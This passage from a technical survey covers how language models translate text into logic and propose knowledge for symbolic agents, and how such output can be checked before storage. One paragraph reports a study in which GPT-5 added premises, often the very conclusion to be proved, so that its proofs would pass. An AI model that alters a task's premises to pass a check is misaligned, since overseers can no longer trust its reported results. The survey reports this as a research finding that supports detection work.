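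Even a sound solver can give a wrong answer if the formulas it receives are wrong, and the risk grows when one specification serves many problems. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) had a language model translate the description of a whole class of problems into a specification, which a cognitive system then used to solve individual cases. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in the specification can affect every case.

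### Constrained decoding

A program can prevent the model from writing malformed formulas, rather than repair them afterwards. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes *grammar-constrained decoding*, in which a parser reads the text so far before each choice and lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. The program removes all the others, and the model chooses from what is left.

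This needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not give. It is also tricky to build, because tokens do not match the symbols of a grammar one to one. A name like `de_energised` may take several tokens, so the parser has to keep track of a half-written name. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) addresses this mismatch.

Suppose the model has written `∀X (` and the grammar lists the agent's own names. The model cannot write `power_off`, so the mask enforces the agent's vocabulary as well as the form. But the grammar has to allow both `may_pull_fuse`, which can lead to the correct rule, and `de_energised`, which can lead to its converse, because each has the form of a sensible rule.

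Experiments with older models show that constraining a model's output to a grammar can improve its form without improving its meaning. In *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024), a smaller model constrained by a grammar rewrote GPT-4's parse trees. The share of well-formed trees rose from 86.0% to 92.5%, but the score for correct bracket placement went from 71.9 to 71.5. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) reports a more alarming error. Asked for meetings that Alice was not attending, a constrained model produced a well-formed query for meetings that she was attending.

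A grammar can also make a translation worse if it cannot express the sentence's meaning. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) found that constrained models did worse than unconstrained ones in some settings, and attributed this to grammars that lacked constructions the test sentences needed.

A missing predicate can cause a model to lose "was due to be" from the log entry about panel 3. If the agent's vocabulary has a predicate for being de-energised but none for a planned shutdown, a model that must write something about the panel's power can only write that it is on or off, and "off" is closer to the entry's wording. If the designer adds `shutdown_planned(X, T)`, the model can write `shutdown_planned(panel3, noon)`, and no rule uses that fact to derive that the panel is safe. Letting the model answer that an entry contains nothing to record also helps. The model can still choose wrongly, so the agent also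 needs to check the fact against its source text before admitting it, as *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does.

### Many wordings, one symbol

A knowledge-based agent already has an ontology, which gives it an advantage over the systems in most translation experiments because those systems have to invent names for each problem. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) found that giving a model the correct names greatly improved its translations, but having a model predict the names first did not work well.

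Letting the model invent names causes errors when a text uses several expressions for one thing. If one sentence becomes `student(ann)` and the next, about "the pupil", becomes `pupil(ann)`, the reasoner treats the two predicates as unrelated. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, call this symbol drift and built a benchmark, SoLT, to measure it. They replaced repeated expressions in five existing sets of logic problems with synonyms, paraphrases or different sentence structures, and kept only the rewritten sentences that an automatic similarity measure rated close to the original. Human and model judges gave the results more than 4 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning and the logic.

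The models did much worse on the reworded problems, as these averages over six combinations of problem set and solver show:

| Model | Original wording | Varied wording | Varied wording, with MenTaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 37% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 57% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 49% | 80% |

(The averages come from the detailed results and do not match the text of the paper, which gives a fall from 0.51 to 0.24.) For most of the problem sets, GPT-4's formulas still ran about as often as before, but the number of errors in the logic rose sharply, so a test of form would have missed the problem.

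Telling the models to use consistent names, even with examples, made no significant difference. MenTaL, the method in the last column, has the model keep a table of expressions and their symbols while it translates. For each new expression, the model adds a row for a new concept, reuses an existing symbol, or splits an entry that overlaps with another. For example, it splits `PopularShow(x)` into `Popular(x) ∧ Show(x)`, which the reasoner can connect to statements about shows in general. The model then revises its earlier formulas to match.

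These are old models, and newer ones probably drift less. The table should remain useful even when these measurements are out of date, because a person can also read and correct it. On the ship, it would record that "the cover is off" and "the door has been left hanging" both mean `open(panel3)`. If the model wrote `cover_off(panel3)` instead, the reasoner would usually fail to reach a conclusion, which is the safer failure. The mismatch becomes dangerous if the agent treats a missing fact as false. An agent that restores the power because it finds no `person_working_on(panel3)` could kill somebody whose presence the model had recorded under another name.

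### Testing what a formula means

**Comparing independent translations.** If two translators each produce a formula for the same sentence, a theorem prover can try to derive each formula from the other. If it succeeds in both directions, the two are true in exactly the same interpretations. If they are not equivalent, there is a countermodel like the ones for panel 3, and a program can often find it. (No program can settle every such question in first-order logic, so in practice some comparisons run out of time.)

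Comparing the formulas as text is no substitute for checking their meaning. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, took the sentence "Holding companies hold several companies" and changed its formula to mean that every holding company holds every company. Smatch++, a standard measure that compares formulas as graphs, still gave the altered version 0.94 out of 1. Their own method, SIV, uses a prover and starts from a correct formula. It derives statements that a good translation must entail, to catch translations that say too little, and statements that a good translation must not entail, to catch those that say too much. On 434 real, expert-audited translations, those with major errors scored 0.20 and correct ones 0.80. The converse of the fuse rule makes both kinds of error, since it drops the ban on live panels and adds a permission that is not in the manual.

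SIV needs a correct formula, which a running agent does not have, so it is most useful for testing a translator before deployment. A running agent can only compare one machine translation with another, and that comparison misses any mistake the model repeats from one call to the next. If both translations turn "unless" into a permission, each is the converse of the correct formula, and the prover will confirm that the two are equivalent.

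**Translating back into language.** The agent can turn the formula back into English so that a person or another model can compare it with the original. VAL, the cooking-game learner, used this check to filter its matches. However, the second translation can hide a mistake in the first. For example, a model given the converse of the fuse rule may write the familiar safety rule, because that is what people normally say about fuses. Models are also not very reliable at translating formulas into English. In *FOL2NS* (2026), nearly all the sentences a model generated from formulas were grammatical and fluent, but fewer than half of the examples fully preserved the logical structure.

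A fixed template avoids this. It would turn the converse into "For every panel X: if X is de-energised, then a technician may pull the fuse in X", which is clumsy but accurate. A crew member still has to notice that this is not what the manual says, and may miss it after reading forty such sentences.

**Trying concrete cases.** Someone writes down a few situations along with the right verdict for each, and a program evaluates the formula in all of them. The live panel with a permitted fuse removal exposes the converse at once. This is probably the easiest test for people who do not read logic, since an electrician can give the verdicts. But it misses any error that none of the cases brings out. Consider this formula:

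∀X (may_pull_fuse(X) → ∃Y de_energised(Y))

This rule allows a technician to pull a fuse if at least one panel anywhere on the ship is off. With only one panel, it is equivalent to the correct rule, so it passes all four cases in the earlier table. To catch the error, someone has to think of a case with two panels, where panel 4 is off and panel 3 is live. The rule then wrongly allows a technician to pull the fuse in panel 3.

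### Was it the translation or the reasoning?

Dividing a system's work into stages helps its designers find which part caused a wrong answer, but only for some faults. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them. When the models did both in one step, between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and the models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof.

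In another version, the models translated each problem first and then had to prove the result without changing the premises. In 909 runs, GPT-5 added premises 107 times, and in more than half of those it added the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A program can catch this by comparing the premises before and after. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them initially, which this comparison cannot detect. A language model acting as judge does not reliably catch mistranslations either. In one of the single-pass runs, the judge missed that DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

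Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, try to separate the two kinds of fault directly. Their system examines a language model's step-by-step reasoning as follows:

1. A language model translates the reasoning into a program in Prolog, a language for facts and if-then rules.
2. It also restates each step more strictly, to bring out hidden assumptions, and translates that version into a second Prolog program.
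3. The system compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two programs. If they differ greatly, or if an apparent mistake disappears after a harmless rewrite such as renaming a variable, it blames the translation.
4. Otherwise, it checks whether each step follows from what came before. It does this by adding the negation of the step to the earlier statements. If all of these can be true together, the step does not follow, and the situation that makes them true is a counterexample.

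SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed faults and false alarms, when tested on 240 hand-checked reasoning traces. It beat every method it was compared with, including a language model used as a judge, and it scored lower without the comparison in step 3.

Repeated rounds of this audit cut translation errors from 20.1% of cases to almost none, but the paper describes these as Prolog syntax errors. The crash rate fell from 5.5% to below 1%, while the rate of all other failures, by subtraction, fell only from 21% to about 18%. The audit therefore repairs form very well, but there is much less evidence that it repairs meaning. Both programs also come from the same language model, so if it misreads a step the same way twice, step 3 can't detect the error, and the system may attribute a translation fault to the reasoning.

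### Whether translation is still worth it

As language models get better at reasoning, it becomes less clear that translation is worth the risk of losing part of the meaning. As early as 2023, Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 72.5% of FOLIO problems correctly with a prover and 75.3% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested this in tax law in *Reasoners or Translators?*. They gave twelve models short descriptions of taxpayers and asked either whether a statement about the case was true or how much tax the person owed. In one condition, the models read the statutes and answered directly. In the other, they translated the case into Prolog facts, and a solver applied statutes already coded by hand.

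| Model | True or false: direct | True or false: Prolog | Tax owed: direct | Tax owed: Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 87.5% |

All twelve models did better on the true-or-false questions when they answered directly, and better on the amounts when they went through Prolog. The gap was clearest on questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether somebody counted as a dependent, where the models averaged about 89% directly and 79% through Prolog. On the amounts, translation helped GPT-4o a lot but raised GPT-5.1's score by only one point. If that trend continues, translation will soon have no advantage in accuracy on problems like these.

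Some of the direct scores may reflect memory, though. The researchers asked the models to pick out the original wording of a test case from several paraphrases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so well that they estimated its prior exposure to the test at about 90%. They then changed the numbers in the statutes and cases. On true-or-false questions involving arithmetic, the average direct score fell from 93% to 78%, while the Prolog score went from 94% to 92%. That comparison somewhat favours Prolog, because the hand-coded rules also generated the new correct answers, and many of the new false statements were only 1–5% away from the true amount. Still, the solver applies an altered statute as reliably as the original, unlike the models reading the text directly.

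Translation also lets people inspect what the system knows, which is the main advantage of an explicit knowledge base. A tax adviser can compare the list of facts with the file, and a program can refuse to answer when the list fails a check. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes a system that could abstain in this way. Answering directly, GPT-5 got 76% of the tax amounts right and 24% wrong. With Prolog and hand-coded statutes, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and abstained on the other 48%.

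Abstaining on 48 cases in 100 avoided 22 errors, which is an improvement if an error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an abstention. An error on a routine tax return may be close to that threshold, but an error about pulling a fuse is far above it, as long as somebody is available to handle the cases the agent hands back.

Not every instruction needs translating into logic. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, describe a system that breaks an instruction into separate constraints, runs code to check those with definite conditions, and leaves matters such as tone to a language model. The fuse rule is worth writing as a formula because an instrument can determine whether a panel is de-energised. An instruction to leave the workspace tidy is not worth formalising, because someone would have to invent a precise definition of "tidy",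 and the reasoner would enforce that definition even if the captain meant something else.

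## Learning concepts, goals and rules from a language model

When a language model translates a sentence into logic, someone can check the result against the sentence. But the model produces general knowledge, such as what a fuse is, where clean mugs belong or how to search a kitchen, from its training, so there is often no sentence to check it against. The agent also keeps and reuses this knowledge, so it needs good reasons to store what the model proposes.

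### Three tests before storage

Designers mostly rely on three tests:

- **Fit with the agent:** the agent can parse the proposal, perceive the things it mentions and do what it requires. A suggestion to look for hot fuses with a thermal camera fails this test on a ship that has no such camera.
- **Fit with the ontology:** the proposal uses concepts that exist, gives each property a value of the right type, respects the limits that a concept inherits, and creates no cycle, such as making every panel a kind of device and every device a kind of panel. An entry that gives a logbook an amperage rating fails.
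- **Successful execution:** the agent uses the proposal, in a simulation or in the world, and reaches its goal. If a stored fact sends a technician to the wrong bin for a spare fuse, this test exposes it as soon as the technician looks inside.

A proposal e fits the ontology perfectly if KB ∪ {e} has a model, meaning that e and the knowledge base could all be true together. But e is true only if it holds in the actual world. Execution tests e against the actual world, but only in the cases the agent tries.

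Testing each part of an entry separately is not enough even to establish that the entry fits the ontology. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026), a study of definitions written by language models, points out that several relations in one entry can jointly make a concept impossible. A reasoner therefore has to check the whole entry together with the ontology.

### STARS: goals that a robot can use

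*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and unusually detailed experiment on the first test. The simulated robot, controlled by a Soar agent, originally learned household tasks from a person who described the goal for each object. The STARS method gets these descriptions from a language model instead. It extracts goals rather than sequences of actions because the agent can plan for itself, and the same goal may need different actions in another kitchen.

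The name stands for search tree, analysis and repair, and selection. The appendix to an earlier version, *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs* (2023), follows a mug in the dish rack through the whole procedure:

1. **Search tree.** Given the agent's prompt, GPT-3's most probable goal was that the mug is in the dishwasher and the dishwasher is turned on. Wherever a token in the answer had a probability below 90%, the agent also followed each alternative above 5%. After "the mug is in the", for example, "dish" had a probability of 48%, "cup" 27% and "cabinet" 21%. Following these branches, up to a fixed depth, produced 13 candidate goals.
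2. **Analysis.** The agent simulates what would happen if it tried to learn from each candidate. Only four passed. The agent could not interpret four others, did not know the word "started" in another, and could see no cabinet in the kitchen. The remaining three asked for an empty dish rack or for the rack itself to go into the cupboard.
3. **Repair.** The agent sends a rejected goal back to GPT-3 with a specific objection, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet." It analyses the new answers in the same way and allows at most two rounds of repair. For the mug, this raised the number of usable goals to six.
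4. **Selection.** GPT-4 receives a numbered list of the usable goals and picks the most reasonable. It chose the cupboard, with the door closed. Choosing by GPT-3's probabilities would have left the mug in the dish rack.

The agent can then ask the user to confirm the goal. If the user says no, GPT-4 selects again from the remaining goals. After five rejections, or when the list runs out, the user has to describe the goal.

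The analysis wrongly treated an empty dish rack as impossible because this agent applied "empty" only to things that can hold liquid. Someone unloading a rack may well want it empty. Putting the mug in a drawer passed the test because the robot could do it. The test therefore shows what a particular agent can use, which is only loosely related to what is sensible.

Kirk and colleagues tried different combinations of these steps on three tasks. The table gives the share of final conditions that the robot met, such as having the mug in the user's preferred place and the cupboard door closed.

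| Method | Tidy kitchen | Store groceries | Organise office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template alone | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Search tree | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search tree and selection | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search tree, analysis and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| All of STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| All of STARS, with the user's yes or no | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The improvement came from filtering and repairing the answers. Collecting more answers did not help by itself, and having GPT-4 choose among untested answers made the kitchen result worse. This makes sense because over 70% of the kitchen answers were unusable, and only 13% were both usable and what the user wanted. For the office, the figures were 85% and 5%.

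Selection helped with the groceries and the office but not with the kitchen, where GPT-4 had no information about which dishes were dirty. The user wanted dishes on the table washed and dishes in the rack put away, but the robot could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. Every goal it used in the kitchen was reasonable, but not always what this user wanted. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, along with two similar hints, completion rose to 92.5%.

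The 100% in the last row is weak evidence of the language model's ability, because the user approved or supplied every goal and the researchers measured success against that same user's preferences. Even the plain prompt template reached 100% with a user's help. The gain was in the user's effort, which fell from 403 words to 127 in the kitchen. Every version needed 76 words of initial instructions, so the words used to check and correct goals fell from 327 to 51, all of them "yes" or "no". But the agent used more than three times as many language-model tokens.

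The agent had stored what it learned, so when the user later repeated the request, "tidy kitchen" was enough. A current model would probably give far fewer unusable answers than GPT-3, but it would still need the user's input on preferences.

### OntoAgent: concepts with a place in an ontology

The STARS robot learns where to put a mug without learning what a mug is. To reason about unfamiliar equipment, an agent needs entries for it in its ontology. In a 2026 experiment, Nirenburg and colleagues used Claude 4.5 to write such entries for OntoAgent.

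The process starts with OntoAgent's semantic analyser, which turns a sentence into a structure of concepts linked by properties. The analyser reports a gap when a word or one of its senses is missing from the lexicon, or when it can connect two nouns only by the vague property RELATED-TO. Even an incomplete analysis narrows down what is missing. In "He baked a strudel for dessert", the word "strudel" may be missing from the lexicon, but the analyser can use the fact that people bake baked goods to propose that a strudel is a baked good.

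The test text was nine sentences of instructions for replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. The analyser flagged six unknown words, two missing senses of known words, and the compound "power panel". For each, the method looks for a suitable existing concept in five ways:

1. a concept with the same name as the word;
2. the concepts behind its synonyms, or behind broader and narrower terms;
3. mentions of the word in existing lexicon entries;
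4. the concepts behind words that occur in similar contexts;
5. concepts whose properties match what the text implies.

For example, the instruction to insert the fuse into the holder uses the word "holder", but the ontology has no concept HOLDER. The related words "receptacle", "socket" and "bracket" lead to the concepts CONTAINER, ELECTRICAL-SOCKET and FASTENER. The text implies that a person can insert an object into a holder, which suits CONTAINER, so the new entry maps "holder" to CONTAINER and adds that it is an instrument of holding. Under what Nirenburg and colleagues call the good-enough principle, the system does not create a new concept if an existing one supports the inferences the agent needs, because near-duplicates would make the ontology harder to maintain.

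"Power panel" was harder. The analyser first combined ENERGY with BOARD-FOR-CONSTRUCTION, which is part of a building and so does not belong on a ship. BOX and CONTAINER have no electrical state, ELECTRICAL-EQUIPMENT has no door, and DEVICE is too general. The method therefore created POWER-PANEL as a new kind of DEVICE that has a door and circuit breakers as parts and is used to distribute electricity.

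A new concept has to pass three checks:

- It creates no cycle in the hierarchy and differs from the other concepts under the same parent.
- The ontology defines each of its properties for the concept itself or for one of its ancestors.
- Its values respect inherited limits. For instance, a circuit breaker is a physical object, so it can be part of a device.

Lexicon entries go through similar checks, including whether the chosen concept supports the inferences the sentence requires. A contradiction with an inherited limit may reflect a real exception, such as penguins, which are birds but cannot fly, so the method sends such cases to a person.

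The experiment produced nine lexicon entries and two new concepts, POWER-PANEL and AMPERAGE, all of which passed. Nirenburg and colleagues were testing viability on one short text and did not measure accuracy at scale. The passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Claude performed every acquisition step, including steps that a conventional program could perform. The description of the searches was also reconstructed afterwards and may not match what the model computed. According to *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026), language models may do well on some ontology tasks and fail on others. An ordinary program can look for cycles and compare types with little computation, so there is little reason to leave those checks to the model.

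### Rules tested by running them

Rules can be tested more directly because the agent can run them. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write Soar rules for water-jug puzzles. The standard puzzle is to measure out exactly 1 litre using a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. Filling the small jug and pouring it into the large one, twice, leaves 1 litre in the small jug. One model, the generator, writes rules for when each move is possible and what it does, and Soar runs them. A second model, the critic, examines the record of the run and suggests changes for the next attempt. The best rules found so far become examples for the generator.

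Yuan and colleagues tested this on 100 puzzles and counted a run as a failure if it had not reached the target after 500,000 decision cycles:

| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decision cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules written by hand | 84 | 27,019 |
| Gemini or Qwen with no example | 0 | – |
| Gemini or Qwen with one example | 55 or 66 | about 20,000 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini or Qwen | 86 or 91 | 14 or 16 |

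The generated rules improved on the hand-written ones mostly in speed. Their solutions were close to the shortest possible, which averaged about 8 cycles. Some rules, for example, avoided returning to an earlier state. The hand-written rules were deliberately basic, so the comparison does not show that the system outperforms an expert trying to write fast rules. Removing the critic cut the success rate by 23 percentage points.

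Reaching the target is stronger evidence that the rules are correct than running without an error, but the target specifies only the amount of water in a jug. A bad rule that set a jug's contents to 1 litre without any pouring would reach it too. Solving one puzzle is also limited evidence that the same rules would work on another.

In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) aimed for rules that carry over to new situations. Their simulated kitchen robot started with no rules and practised five kinds of task, such as finding or slicing an object. Whenever no rule applied, the agent asked GPT-4 for an action, then for a rule in English that would lead to the same action in similar situations, and finally for Python code to implement the rule.

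The agent has several ways to catch bad rules. It replays each new rule on the situation that prompted it to confirm that the rule's conditions hold there, which mostly finds coding errors. A critic, also a language model, looks for unnecessary conditions that happened to be true at the time. Rules can also have too few conditions. One rule had the robot pick up any object it was supposed to move if it could see the object and had a free gripper, even if the object was already in the right place. The robot could then pick it up and put it down forever, so the agent watches for repeated states and queries GPT-4 for another action when it finds one.

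Training produced 27 rules. In a kitchen not used in training, the agent achieved all 45 test goals, 42 of them without GPT-4. An agent that queried GPT-4 for every action achieved 44, failing to find a mug because it treated a cup as equivalent. It also used about 103,000 tokens per slicing task, while the agent with stored rules used none.

One of the successful rules required the robot to put each object from the countertop into an *empty* receptacle. The rule passed because the robot cleared all five objects from the counter in each of three trials, but each object went into its own cabinet. This took about 7.5 steps per object, compared with 5.1 for the agent that decided case by case. The rule would also be a problem in a kitchen with more objects than cabinets.

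The agent also scores its rules, which should gradually favour the better ones. A rule's utility U is the average of 0.95^Δ over the uses that count, where Δ is the time between applying the rule and declaring the task done. A rule used five steps before the end gets 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and the rule that declares the task done gets 1. But during training the agent decides when it is done, so a rule that declares success too early also gets 1. Zhu and Simmons instructed GPT-4 to choose "done" only when it was absolutely certain, and report that this worked in their experiments.

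The scores also have a fairly weak effect on behaviour. The agent chooses among applicable rules with probability proportional to e^U, where U is a rule's utility. If two rules apply, with utilities of 1 and 0, it picks the better one with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and the worse one about 27% of the time.

General facts receive less scrutiny than rules in this design. If a rule depends on whether eggs are commonly stored in the fridge, the agent asks GPT-4 and saves the answer for later tasks and other kitchens. The agent does not test the answer first, although the right answer varies between households.

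### False knowledge that passes the tests

Nirenburg and colleagues object to testing knowledge by its results. They argue against STARS that an agent can complete a task despite having false knowledge, and against NL2GenSym that code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. These criticisms are somewhat unfair, since STARS tests goals before the robot uses them and NL2GenSym requires its rules to reach a target. But the general point is right, and the rule about empty receptacles is a good example.

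They prefer to test an entry against the ontology, which they call semantic validation. Unlike execution, this can find a mistake before the agent uses the entry. But an entry can satisfy every constraint in the ontology and still be false.

One of OntoAgent's own entries may be an example. The experiment mapped "fuse" to CIRCUIT-BREAKER, with some added limits, so POWER-PANEL has circuit breakers as parts, although the instructions mention only fuses. Both are physical objects, so the types are correct. The difference hardly matters for carrying a fuse from a panel to a bin, and the mapping would be acceptable under the good-enough principle. But a person can reset a tripped circuit breaker, whereas a blown fuse has to be replaced. If the ontology recorded that circuit breakers can be reset, and nothing in the entry for "fuse" blocked the inheritance, the agent could send a technician to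 reset a blown fuse.

A false rule can even pass all three tests. Suppose a language model proposes this one for the ship:

```
de_energised(X)  ←  open(X)
```

The rule is that any open panel is de-energised. The agent can parse it, door sensors detect which panels are open, both properties apply to panels, and the rule creates no cycle in the ontology. If the crew happens to lock out and test every panel before opening it during the trial period, each repair also goes well. But the rule is false, because opening a door does not cut the power. The first time someone opens a live panel that holds a blown fuse, the agent will authorise a technician to pull the fuse, even though no log entry was misread.

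The best measurements of what ontology checks miss come from database queries rather than stored entries. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, give the example of a query that should find who founded Dublin but instead finds people born there. The wrong query passes the ontology check because all its types are correct.

They then introduced faults into correct queries for UniProt, a protein database, and tested checks based on different ontologies. Checks based on the expert-curated ontology caught none of the 245 changes of meaning, such as replacing a minimum with a maximum, and 3% of the faults that replaced one item with another of the same type. Checks based on an ontology derived from the data caught 0% and 6%, respectively. Checks based on one ontology written by a language model caught about a quarter of the changes of meaning but also flagged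 29% of the correct queries.

The curated ontology also flagged 15% of the correct queries, largely because it did not define every term used in the data. An agent that relied on such an ontology to screen new knowledge would reject some true entries.

A language model that read the original question was much better at catching changes in meaning, and caught all 41 that it judged. But when agents revised their real answers in response to its objections, they spoiled more answers than they fixed. A second model may be useful for choosing what a person should review, but these results give little support for letting it decide alone.

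### What a person can confirm

A user's confirmation is most reliable when the question is about that user's preferences. If the user says that clean mugs go in the cupboard, the agent can accept this as correct for that kitchen. On a technical question, the reliability of the answer depends on whether the user knows the subject. Lindes and Skiker propose human confirmation for their kitchen agent, and it works well for the location of the salt. On the ship, the agent should ask an electrician about electrical safety or check the entry against the equipment manual.

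It also matters which proposals the person sees. OntoAgent's method accepts entries that pass its checks and flags those that contradict an inherited limit. A reviewer who looked only at flagged entries would see the true statement that penguins cannot fly, but not the doubtful entry for "fuse". The workflow in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* uses the checks to remove bad candidates before a curator reviews the rest. This takes more of the curator's time, but the extra time is worth it for rules that affect safety because the curator may notice an entry that is well formed but false.

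Good questions can make such a review easier. Ontology designers use competency questions, which an ontology should be able to answer correctly. *VSPO* (2025) trained a language model to write questions that expose mismatches between a concept's definition in words and its formal description. The model outperformed GPT-4.1 at this, but a person still has to verify the questions.

The rule about open panels shows why the wording of the agent's question matters. If the agent asks an electrician, "Panel 3 is open. Is it de-energised?", the electrician may correctly say yes because the crew has already locked it out. That answer confirms a fact about one panel on one day but doesn't support the rule. The agent should ask, "Does opening a panel's door always cut its power?", and any electrician will say no.

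## Admitting facts from documents: source support and what a certificate proves

Unlike most general knowledge, a particular fact usually comes from a specific text. When a language model reads a ship's log and writes `de_energised(panel3)`, the agent can compare that statement with the log entry before admitting it as a fact. This comparison is a source check, which tests whether a statement is supported by the text or observation it came from.

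Many systems that pair a language model with a solver skip this step and test only whether the solver can run each premise. Li and colleagues designed CPUNeSy to check premises before the solver uses them, and their experiments separate the solver's effect from that of the checks.

### How a false statement moves into the premises

Suppose a language model decides by itself whether the fuse in panel 3 may be pulled. It might write that the shutdown was planned for noon, that it is now two o'clock, and that the panel is therefore off. The mistake is in the middle of the argument. If the same model works with a solver, it writes `de_energised(panel3)` as a premise instead. The false statement is now at the start of the argument, where it is harder to notice because every later step is valid.

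In one test that shows this, Li and colleagues had models extract values from clinical notes and pass them to 55 verified medical calculators. Given the correct values, the calculators reproduced every correct answer in the benchmark. But when a model called Seed 2.0 Lite extracted the values, 103 of the 969 answers were wrong because the extracted values were wrong. Under a stricter policy that also required two extractions to agree, 61 of 858 answers were still wrong.

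The check is still necessary with newer models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

### Supported is not the same as true

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a theoretical design for retrieving knowledge, distinguish what a passage asserts from what a model reports that it asserts. They call the former attestation and the latter extraction. A model can only supply an extraction, so something independent of the model has to establish the attestation before the fact enters the knowledge base. Whether the passage is right is a further question. For panel 3, the possibilities are these:

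| Log entry | What happened | Does the entry support `de_energised(panel3)`? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Panel 3 was due to be de-energised at noon" | the shutdown was late | no | no |
| "Panel 3 was due to be de-energised at noon" | the crew locked out and tested the panel but did not record it | no | yes |
| "Panel 3 de-energised, locked out and tested" | the technician had worked on panel 5 by mistake | yes | no |
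| "Panel 3 de-energised, locked out and tested" | the entry is correct | yes | yes |

A perfect source check would reject the fact in the first two rows and admit it in the last two, including the row where it is false. Passing the check therefore does not ensure a true conclusion. The guarantee that Wang and Wu prove, like that of forward chaining, holds only if every admitted fact is true and every rule is valid, and the agent cannot prove that a log entry is correct merely by reading it.

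They recommend that designers measure how often their admission check is wrong and report the figure with the system's other results, which is good advice that few designers follow. But they are too generous in counting a test of form and type among the checks that could justify admission, because `de_energised(panel3)` would pass that test even if the panel were live.

### CPUNeSy's gate

CPUNeSy puts a program called a gate between the language model and the knowledge base. Its design works as follows:

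1. The language model reads a source and proposes a fact or an if-then rule, along with the evidence for it.
2. The gate checks that the proposal is well typed and that the source supports it. If either check fails, the gate rejects the proposal. Otherwise it admits the proposal and records the evidence and the version of the checker.
3. For each question, the model extracts the facts of the case twice. If the two attempts lead to different answers, the system abstains.
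4. A deterministic reasoner derives the answer from the admitted facts and rules.
5. The gate checks the derivation. It must be complete and free of circular steps, start only from admitted premises, use a valid inference at every step, and stay within a length limit.
6. The system returns the answer with a certificate, which contains the derivation and a list of the premises it depends on.

One test question, about Chinese contract law, shows what a certificate looks like. Chen and Zhou sign a subscription form agreeing to conclude a full service contract within thirty days. At the deadline, Chen refuses without cause. The question is whether Zhou may claim damages.

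| Line | Statement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the document is a subscription form | the story |
| 2 | it contains an agreement to conclude a contract later | the story |
| 3 | its parties and subject can be determined | the story |
| 4 | Chen refuses to conclude the main contract | the story |
| 5 | the document is a preliminary contract | lines 1–3 and a judicial interpretation, article 6 |
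| 6 | Chen has failed in the duty to conclude the contract | lines 4 and 5 and the same interpretation, article 7 |
| 7 | Zhou may claim for breach of a preliminary contract | lines 5 and 6 and the Civil Code, article 495 |

Both extractions produced the same four facts, and the answer was correct. Anyone can replay lines 5 to 7 by looking up each rule and confirming that its conditions appear above. This takes time proportional to the length of the derivation. (Li and colleagues reconstructed this particular derivation afterwards from the stored facts, because not every version of their system saved complete certificates.)

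Replaying the derivation does not test lines 1 to 4. If the story had given Chen a good reason to refuse and the model had missed it, the model would have written the same four facts, and the derivation would still have replayed without error.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about this design that depends on two assumptions:

- **The source checker is sound:** it accepts a fact or rule only if the source supports it.
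- **The inference verifier is sound:** it accepts a step only if the conclusion follows from the premises.

If both hold, then after any series of additions and deletions, every stored premise has a record of support that someone can recheck, and every certified answer follows from the current premises by a derivation within the length limit. Withdrawing a source also removes the saved conclusions that depend on it. The proof shows that each operation the system can perform preserves these properties. For example, when the premises change, the system rechecks its saved conclusions against the new ones and discards any that fail.

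The assumption about inference is easy to satisfy because a program can verify each step just by checking that the rule is in the knowledge base and that its conditions are already established.

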